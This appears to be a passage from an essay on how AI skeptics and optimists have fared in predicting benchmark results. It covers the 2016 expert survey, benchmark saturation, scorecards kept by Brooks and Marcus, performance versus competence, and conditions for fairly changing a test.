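The last bias comes from how researchers design tests. A team that wants to publish a hard test tries out ideas and keeps those that current models fail, sometimes by running the models as a filter. This guarantees that current models fail the published test, which makes skeptics look more accurate about present systems. Selecting the most severe weaknesses also makes a quick recovery more likely, because the failures will be partly due to bad luck or bad prompting, which the next attempt may not repeat. Skeptics' predictions about future systems therefore look less accurate.

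### What researchers expected in advance

A forecast made before anyone knows the answer does not depend on memory. In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017) asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when AI would reach 32 milestones. They got 352 responses, a 21 percent response rate, and put each milestone to a random group of at least 24 respondents.

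Several milestones are variants of tasks that machines had already mastered. AlphaGo had just beaten Lee Sedol, so one question was when a program would beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they had played. The survey's estimates were about 50,000 games for Lee and 100 million for AlphaGo, 2,000 times as many. Another question, which addressed the complaint that Atari programs needed hundreds of hours of practice, was when a program would beat novices at half of the games after 20 minutes of practice.

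The forecast year in the table is the one by which the group as a whole gave the milestone a 50 percent chance.

| Milestone | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Go, with no more practice games than a top player | 2034 | Not met by 2023 |
| Half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play | 2023 | Not met by 2023 |
| All Atari games, better than professional testers | 2025 | Probably met in 2020, but disputed |
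| StarCraft II, from video of the screen | 2022 | Not met by 2023 |
| New levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | Not met by 2023 |
| Any computer game, at novice level within 10 minutes | 2028 | Not met by 2023 |
| Sorting lists much longer than any in training | 2022 | Met by 2023 |

Most of the verdicts come from Levermore (2023), who checked all 32 milestones in February 2023. The survey had defined a milestone as feasible if a leading laboratory could reach it within a year of trying. Levermore therefore gave each one an extra year and asked which had been publicly reached by then.

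EfficientZero, described in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), had come closest to the 20-minute milestone. It learns a model of each game and uses it to look ahead. After two hours of play on each of 26 games, its median score was 1.16 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player's score. It beat the human player in 14 games. DeepMind's original Atari program had a median of 0.96 on the same games after 500 times as much data.

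EfficientZero therefore met the "half of the games" part of the milestone a little more than a year before the forecast date, but with six times the allowed practice. That falls short of the survey's wording, which allowed 20 minutes, though it could count as meeting the milestone if the question was about learning as quickly as people do.

Judges disagreed about whether AI had met the survey's milestone for Atari games. In 2020 DeepMind announced that its program Agent57 had beaten the human baseline on all 57 games of the usual test set, but the milestone was "all Atari games", and there are several hundred. In *Atari early*, Katja Grace argued that researchers had picked most of the 57 more or less at random, so a program that could play them could probably be adapted to the rest within a year. On that reading, the milestone was met about five years early. Levermore marked it as unmet.

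Levermore judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened, while the respondents' probabilities implied about 9. The respondents' *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), was 0.21. Lower is better, and answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25. The respondents would have scored worse if they had expected everything 1.5 times later or sooner.

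The results by field support the skeptics in a way the total doesn't show. By Levermore's count, respondents had given four game milestones at least even odds of being reached by then, but only the poker milestone had been. Game playing and robotics had progressed more slowly than respondents expected, and text and programming faster. The demand that machines learn from human-like amounts of practice has held up especially well, and KataGo still learns from tens of millions of games.

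However, these forecasts depend on how the question was worded and how the answers were averaged. The survey used two wordings, one asking for the year by which a milestone would reach a given probability and the other for its probability by a given year. Levermore's median for the Go milestone, which uses only the first wording, is 8.5 years, while the published figure is 17.6. A forecast that can halve for these reasons can't tell us much about a particular variant.

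Later surveys mostly brought the dates forward. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed some of the 2016 respondents again in late 2019 and found that they expected several near-term milestones sooner than before. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the fall of 2023 and compared their forecasts for 32 tasks with those from a survey a year earlier. The expected date had moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, and on average it moved a year earlier. The forecast for the Atari milestone moved later between 2016 and 2023. The 2016 group had expected it by about 2023, but in 2023 researchers still expected it within the next ten years.

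GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 meets the milestone of playing any new game after ten minutes, two years ahead of the forecast, but only for small games. The survey specified a randomly selected computer game, "including difficult ones", and nobody has shown that an AI can do this with large commercial games.

### How long benchmarks last

Broad studies of benchmarks provide a check on the table, because they don't depend on which claims became famous. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in vision and language, and found that a large fraction soon approached saturation and that many others never came into wide use. The unused ones matter here because even an easy test can go unbeaten if nobody tries to beat it.

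They also found that progress often came in bursts that nobody had foreseen. On ARC-AGI-1, AI systems made little progress for more than four years, then beat it within months. A variant that has gone unsolved for years may therefore be solved soon, and its age is a poor guide to how long it will last.

Douwe Kiela and colleagues, who ran a project to write tests that adapt to new models, pointed out in 2021 that machines were reaching human level on benchmarks in less and less time. They took well over a decade on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits from the 1990s, and only about a year on GLUE, a collection of language tests from 2018. This agrees with the table and suggests that the speed at which benchmarks have fallen since 2024 continues an older trend. But computers were weaker and there were fewer researchers when the older benchmarks came out, so the comparison reflects the growth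 of the field more than the difficulty of the tests.

### Skeptics who keep score

Brooks is one of the few skeptics with a record that others can check. On January 1, 2018, three months after the essay on AlphaGo and Deep Blue, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most are predictions that something will not happen before a given year.

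Brooks (2026) concludes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that his predictions have held up well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. He had predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive between 2023 and 2027 and would build on work already published. Language models filled that role in 2023, building on a paper from 2017, though Brooks admits he had no idea it would be language models. He was also right that nobody would demonstrate a robot able to get around an ordinary cluttered home before 2026. He was wrong to expect conversational programs that remember a long shared history to be in wide use by 2025.

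Brooks judges his own predictions, which matters most for driverless taxis. He predicted that no major US city would have a service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo, Google's sister company, was running such taxis in five cities in 2025. Brooks has a category called "hemming and hawing" for cases like this, where an achievement looks like the one he said would take longer but isn't what people had been promised. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, explains that Waymo's staff can step in remotely when a car is confused. This is true, but the published prediction did not mention remote help, and a less sympathetic judge would call it a miss. To his credit, he also made his prediction about taxis in 50 cities easier to prove wrong by accepting services like Waymo's, and he still expects to be right.

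His good record doesn't carry over to variant claims, because none of his predictions concerns an altered version of a task that machines had already mastered. They are mostly about products that have to work reliably in the physical world at a price people will pay, and progress there has been slow.

In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus (2025) rated his seven main predictions for 2024 as "pretty much right on the money", with a possible exception for OpenAI's o3. The exception is large because one of the seven was that 2024 would bring no massive advance, and o3 passed the average person on ARC-AGI-1 that December. He also predicted seven to ten models at GPT-4's level, but more than ten companies had one by the end of the year. He was right about a price war. For 2025 he correctly predicted, with high confidence, that artificial general intelligence would not arrive, while Elon Musk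 had guessed that AI would be smarter than any single person by about the end of that year.

His record on particular errors is worse. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* points out that later versions of GPT fixed most of the mistakes on his lists. Marcus agreed that any given question was now more likely to get a right answer, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. Sometimes a model that didn't make the mistake was already available. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* describes a test Marcus ran in early 2025, in which GPT-4o left several states out of a table of all 50. The post's writer made the same request to o1, which OpenAI was already selling for $20 a month, and got all 50.

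The largest attempt at an audit is *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (2026), by a programmer who goes by davegoldblatt. It scored 2,218 testable claims from 474 of Marcus's posts against the evidence up to March 2, 2026. Marcus came out right more often than wrong, and did best on specific technical criticisms. This fits the table, where claims about current systems nearly always held.

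The audit is weak evidence, however, because Claude and ChatGPT did all the scoring and no person checked the verdicts. In a discussion reproduced on the news site frontpage, davegoldblatt conceded that using language models to judge claims about language models is circular, and offered no clean solution. Another participant objected that Marcus had become more accurate by criticizing language models only where most people already agree. The audit also counts each claim equally, so a remark about one chatbot's blunder has the same weight as a forecast that the whole industry will collapse.

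Optimists have been wrong too. In December 2022 the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether an image program would win Scott Alexander's bet during 2023, with Edwin Chen of Surge AI as the judge. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) shows that 85 people took part and that the community put the chance at 90 percent. The answer was no, and the bet was not won until June 2025.

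## What does failure on a variant show, and when is changing the test fair?

Skeptics have nearly always been right that current AI systems would fail the variant they named. Many conclude from these failures that the systems never had the skill they seemed to show on the base task. But that conclusion infers ability from performance on one test, and people get this inference wrong both by crediting systems with skills they lack and by denying skills they have.

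### From performance to competence

Psychologists and linguists distinguish *performance*, what someone does on a particular occasion, from *competence*, the ability behind it. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, give two examples of a mismatch between them. A student who cheats on a test performs well without the competence, and one who knows the material may fail out of nerves.

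We guess other people's competence from their performance, and we are usually right. Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, argued that the same guess goes wrong with machines. A program of the time could label a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. A person who gives that label can also point to the baby, knows how its eyes and feet fit together, and could work out where to hold a bottle. The program could do none of these things, and Brooks expected it to label a grotesque collage of baby parts as a baby too.

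The guess works for people because we know from long experience which human abilities go together. A machine's abilities depend on its training and design, so they may go together differently. Some reasoning models did well at competition mathematics but badly at simple games similar to tic-tac-toe, which we would hardly ever see in a person. As Chollet argued, a machine may also have acquired its skill through far more practice than any person could do.

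Failures can mislead as well. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives two examples from research on infants and apes. Babies drop their favorite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface, so they do expect things to fall. They may drop the toys because they can't control their hands well. Chimpanzees raised around people don't learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. His failure is much better evidence about chimpanzees' capacity for language than their silence is, because signing doesn't require a human vocal tract.

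*Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems for awareness, cites a useful definition from Harding and Sharadin, by which a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". Most disputes about variants concern which conditions are appropriate.

### How much should one failure change your mind?

How much a failure shows depends on the conditions of the test. Suppose you think a system is equally likely to have a general method for a task or to have learned only the familiar cases. Now imagine 200 such systems, 100 of each kind, taking a fair test on a variant. Say 90 of the systems without the method fail, along with 20 of those with it, because even a good method sometimes goes wrong. If your system is among the 110 that fail, the chance that it has the method drops from 50 percent to 20/110, or about 18 percent.

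Now suppose that something unrelated to the skill, such as confusing instructions or a tight time limit, makes 60 of the 100 systems with the method fail. There are now 150 failures, so the chance that a failing system has the method is 60/150, or 40 percent. A failure therefore lowers the chance from 50 percent to 40 percent, instead of to 18 percent.

The table adds two more cases, with invented but plausible numbers. In one, somebody has searched for an input that makes systems fail, and in the other, nobody could pass the test.

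| Test | Failures without the method (of 100) | Failures with the method (of 100) | Chance of the method after a failure | Chance of the method after a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 90 | 20 | 18% | 89% |
| Outside obstacles | 90 | 60 | 40% | 80% |
| Input found by searching | 99 | 95 | 49% | 83% |
| Impossible | 100 | 100 | 50% | No successes |

Apple's Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks belongs in the last row, so the models' failure on it should not have changed anyone's mind. Their failures with eight disks were evidence, because that answer fit within the output limit.

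In the second and third rows, a success tells you much more than a failure, so people who cite failures on badly designed tests are relying on the less informative result. Repeating a bad test doesn't help much either. A second failure caused by the same time limit adds almost nothing, but a second independent failure on the fair test would lower the chance from 18 percent to about 5 percent.

The third row understates the evidence from the ring attack on Go programs, because KataGo kept losing to new rings after training on earlier ones. A player with a general way of counting liberties should not keep losing in the same way.

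The calculation also assumes that a system either has the method or lacks it. KataGo's skill declines gradually as the board grows, so a better question is how wide a range of variants the method works on.

Nobody knows the true failure rates for a real system, but researchers can estimate the effect of the obstacles by giving the same test, under the same conditions, to people who certainly know the method. If most of them fail too, the test is in the second row. Comprehension checks, like those for base 9, can rule out misunderstood instructions.

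### Making the comparison fair

Firestone's recommendations for comparing people and machines on equal terms include limiting the machine as nature limits people, and limiting people as engineers limit the machine. Image classifiers, for example, confidently give some meaningless patterns bizarre-seeming labels, such as "crossword puzzle" or "armadillo", but they have to pick from a fixed list and can't answer "black and white stripes". When Zhou and Firestone limited people in the same way, by showing them the patterns and making them choose from such labels, people agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.

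His third recommendation is to adapt the task to each participant. People can recognize an airplane from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy collapses suddenly when the patch shrinks below a certain size. A network's accuracy declines gradually. Some researchers took this as a fundamental difference in how people and networks see, but they had chosen the patches by testing people. When Christina Funke and colleagues used networks to choose the patches, the networks' accuracy also collapsed suddenly. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) warns that human bias can affect how researchers interpret such experiments.

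Language models face obstacles of their own. If you ask a model which is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", it may answer wrongly. But models also assign a probability to any text, and Hu and Frank found that comparing the probabilities of two such sentences often gives better results. The question tests whether the model can talk about grammar, which is a separate skill. Millière and Rathkopf, who describe this experiment, also mention limits on how long a model may reason, and memorized answers that interfere with a general method the model has learned.

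In one study, people did better than language models on sentences with several clauses nested inside each other, but the conditions were clearly unequal. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen.

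If a defender can blame every failure on some outside obstacle, no failure will ever count. Researchers can avoid this by removing the suspected obstacle and running the test again, as they did with Nim. Firestone's example of a machine failure that remains after such retesting is judging whether two simple shapes are the same or different. Nine image networks were at or near chance on such problems. On one problem, the best network was still not much above chance after a million examples, while people needed six. Firestone found no unfair condition to blame, and concluded that these networks really differed from people.

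He was right to limit this conclusion to networks of the kind tested. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, found that certain transformers, first trained on other pictures, learned the distinction and applied it almost perfectly to new kinds of shapes. *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks* (2024) tested a transformer of this type on 13 new sets of shapes, and it did not do well on seven. The original failure was real, and a different network removed much of it, but researchers still dispute how general the new skill is.

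### Looking at how a system got its answer

Researchers can also ask a system to explain its rule. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using ConceptARC, a set of 480 ARC-style puzzles, each built around a simple idea such as "above and below". The models received each grid as a table of numbers standing for colors. In this format, OpenAI's o3 solved 75.6 percent of the puzzles when it could run code, compared with 73 percent for people.

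But about 27 percent of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or relied on something the designers had not intended, compared with about 7 percent for people. In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by color number, and removing the first two. The color numbers are arbitrary, and the rule fits the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

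The comparison is imperfect because about 19 percent of the rules that people gave with correct answers were too unclear to classify, and because the people saw pictures instead of numbers. Still, it suggests that renumbering the colors would be a fair variant, since this would break a method that depends on the particular numbers but not a general one.

When the models had to work from pictures, scoring only their answer grids understated their reasoning instead of overstating it. In that test, o3 got only 29.2 percent of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40 percent of the puzzles. It often understood the puzzle and then drew the answer wrongly.

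A rule that differs from the human one isn't necessarily worse. Millière and Rathkopf call it *mechanistic chauvinism* to assume that a machine lacks a skill because it does the task differently from a person. A program that adds by an unfamiliar but general method can still add, unlike one that only looks up memorized sums. Having the skill depends on how many new cases the method can handle, which is why variants are useful.

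Brooks breaks this rule in his later writing. In *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, he says that language models "cannot reason at all", partly because they don't do what people do when they reason. That may be a sensible way to use the word, but it means no test score could show him wrong. He also predicts that people who say the models reason will badly misjudge how well the technology works, which is easier to check.

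### People fail altered tasks too

The best-known example comes from chess. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, showed a master, a strong amateur and a beginner a position from a real game for five seconds, then asked them to set it up from memory. In middle-game positions with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon put the pieces on random squares, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions.

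They argue that a master sees a real position as a few familiar groups of four or five pieces, which are easier to remember than 25 separate ones. A random position contains hardly any such groups. Skeptics similarly suspect that neural networks depend on patterns that come up often in training.

The experiment had only three players, and later work has qualified its result. *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) combined 24 studies with a total of 903 participants, in fields from chess to music and programming. Experts still remembered random material somewhat better than novices did. The correlation between expertise and memory was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for unpublished studies with weaker results. Sala and Gobet attribute this to a few familiar patterns that turn up even in random material.

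Remembering a position is also a different skill from playing it. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* describes a closer comparison by Bilalić and colleagues, in which players had to solve problems from openings they did not usually play. They did so much worse that a grandmaster played only at the level of a master, though a master is still far stronger than almost anyone else.

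People also reason less well about unfamiliar content. In a classic puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. You have to say which cards to turn over to check the rule. The answer is A and 7, since nothing on the back of the 4 could break the rule, and only about one person in ten gets it. But if the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, most people see that they should check the beer drinker and the sixteen-year-old, although the logic is identical. In 2022 Lampinen and colleagues gave language models this puzzle and other tests of logic, and found that the models also reasoned better when the content was realistic or the conclusion believable.

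Images designed to fool machines can also fool people. Firestone describes an experiment by Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues, who altered pictures until several networks misread them. They first passed each picture through a model of the human retina, so the changes had to work on details that an eye can pick up. An altered cat took on doglike features, and people who saw it only briefly tended to call it a dog.

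People are still clearly steadier than models in several ways when a task changes. Networks trained on clean photographs did far worse than people on noisy ones. People counted the legs on altered animals about as well as on normal ones, while most models didn't. People also do much better with more time, and they can take longer over a strange position. They learn during the test too, as a Go player does after losing a ring of stones.

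The fair comparison is with how people actually do on the altered task. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the word *anthropofabulation* for the habit of judging animals and machines against an inflated idea of human ability. Apple's researchers came close to this habit with their untested remark about pupils.

### Good reasons to change a test

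If a model may have seen the questions, or can answer them by a shortcut, its score no longer reliably measures the intended skill, and it is fair to use a new test. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, adds that the names of tests often overstate what they measure. Researchers name a benchmark after the skill they hope it measures, such as reading comprehension or language understanding. When machines outscore the paid online workers who set the human baseline, the press reports that computers read better than people. But the test covered only a narrow version of reading, and many such tests contain statistical patterns that reveal the answer without any reading.

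Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, attributes the problem to confusing two kinds of test. A task-oriented test measures how well a system does a particular job, which is enough for a program that schedules deliveries. An ability-oriented test uses answers to its questions only as evidence of a broader ability. Many of the arguments in this history arose because people took a task-oriented result as a measure of ability, then felt cheated when a critic asked for a second task.

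A critic who rejects a test only after a machine has passed it should be able to show what was wrong with it. The HellaSwag paper did this for SWAG, an earlier test from the same team, by showing that BERT could usually pick the right ending without seeing the scene. That fault justified replacing SWAG with HellaSwag, whatever one thinks of language models.

### A new bar after every success

Changing the test looks suspicious when a skeptic names a harder task each time a machine succeeds and never says which success would matter. Pinker's contribution to the 2022 debate is the most careful defense against this charge, though it has a drawback. In the exchange Aaronson published, Pinker defined intelligence roughly as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy can be smart under professional rules and stupid under college rules, so he concluded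 that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that "general intelligence" is a meaningless idea.

Aaronson admitted that he could not define general intelligence, but gave an example that he thought would settle the matter. His example was a program that says whatever Einstein would have said, a thousand times faster. With the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. Pinker replied that current AI wasn't heading in this direction, and that speed helps little when the number of possible theories grows exponentially. He added that the program would also repeat Einstein's worst political advice faster. Aaronson answered that a copy of Einstein would already have his talent for finding the right theory, in addition to the speed.

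Pinker thinks there are no goalposts for general intelligence, so on his view he can't have moved them. But then a blunder can't be evidence that AI is far from general intelligence either. It can only count against a specific claim, such as that people process language the way GPT-3 does, and Pinker mostly used blunders that way. His remarks about usefulness were easier to test. He wrote that no one was using GPT-3 to answer email or write articles, except to show what it could do. Five months later ChatGPT came out, and people began using language models for both. To his credit, he also admitted that these networks had refuted his own intuitions.

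Aaronson preferred questions that later results would settle. He expected to know by the end of the decade whether larger models could reject absurd premises, avoid contradicting themselves and produce original mathematical proofs. AI systems already produce such proofs. He also noticed that Marcus and Alexander differed much less in their probabilities for what AI would do by 2030 than their rhetoric suggested.

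*Summits and Goalposts*, by gus1365199, a blogger who teaches a graduate seminar, offers a way to tell good revisions from bad ones. A climber who reaches what looked like the top may find that the mountain goes on, and can honestly say so. To separate such *false summits* from moved goalposts, the essay borrows the philosopher Imre Lakatos's distinction between progressive and degenerating research programs. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers proposed an unseen planet, calculated where it should be, and found Neptune there, which is the mark of a progressive program. Earlier astronomers who put the Earth at the center had kept adding circles to the planets' paths. Their program was degenerating because the added circles explained old observations but led to no new discoveries.

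By this standard the ARC tests are progressive, because they come from a positive theory of intelligence and each version defines what the next skill should look like. A critic's position is degenerating if the critic only adds reasons why the latest success doesn't count.

The distinction is useful, but it works best in hindsight. Astronomers later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. They reasoned just as they had with Neptune, but Vulcan didn't exist, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained the oddity. A new ARC test is also a weaker prediction than the Neptune calculation, because its designers already know that current systems fail it. To make an equally bold prediction, a critic has to make a claim about systems that don't exist yet.

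### Four conditions for a fair change

The critic should name the variant before the result is known, because a critic who picks one after seeing a system fail it has predicted nothing. The New York Times turned to Go right after computers had won at chess, but long before any program could play Go well. Its claim about Go was therefore a forecast, though it proved wrong. The switch still looks like an excuse if chess was supposed to be the test of machine intelligence.

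A fair claim also needs a passing standard and a deadline. Scott Alexander's bet with Vitor had both, as well as a judge, so it was clear that Vitor lost. Marcus's test of whether programs could draw a horse riding an astronaut had no passing standard, so the two sides can still argue about whether programs have passed it.

The third requirement is that people be tested too, under the same conditions as the AI. The study of simplified Atari games had a human baseline, but only the people could keep learning on the altered versions. Scoring only each person's first attempt would have shown how well people transfer a skill immediately, separately from how well they adapt during play.

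Finally, the critic should say in advance what a success would prove. When programs did well on the Winograd sentences, Marcus and his co-authors had a decent reason to doubt that common sense had improved. But they would have been more convincing if someone had written down beforehand which score on which sentences would count as progress.

Few people meet all four conditions. A claim that misses one can still be worth investigating, but it shouldn't count as a forecast when someone tallies who was right.

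### Enthusiasts change the test too

Mitchell notes that companies failed to deliver the self-driving cars they had promised by 2020, "despite attempts to redefine 'full self-driving' into existence". Redefining a goal to make it easier for the machine is as hard to argue with as making it harder.

A more common method is to choose favorable conditions. Hernández-Orallo distinguishes three ways to sum up a system's results on a set of problems. The average weights each problem by how likely it is to come up, the worst case is the lowest result, and the best case is the highest. Researchers usually report an average, but they often choose the problems themselves, which can bring the average close to the best case. Critics who look for failures report something close to the worst case. If a system solves 95 of 100 problems, its makers can accurately report success on those 95, and a critic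 can accurately report failure on the other five.

Hernández-Orallo also describes a Turing test that Kevin Warwick organized in 2014 at the Royal Society in London. In a Turing test, judges chat by text and try to tell a program from a person. The results did not differ significantly from those of similar contests held yearly since 1991, but they received enormous publicity, which Hernández-Orallo called preposterous. In 2026 many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 with an earlier model's, although the two had used different harnesses.

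The four conditions also apply to these claims. A company that says its model has matched people should state beforehand which software it will use, how many attempts it will allow and which problems it will include, and then publish the failures along with the successes.
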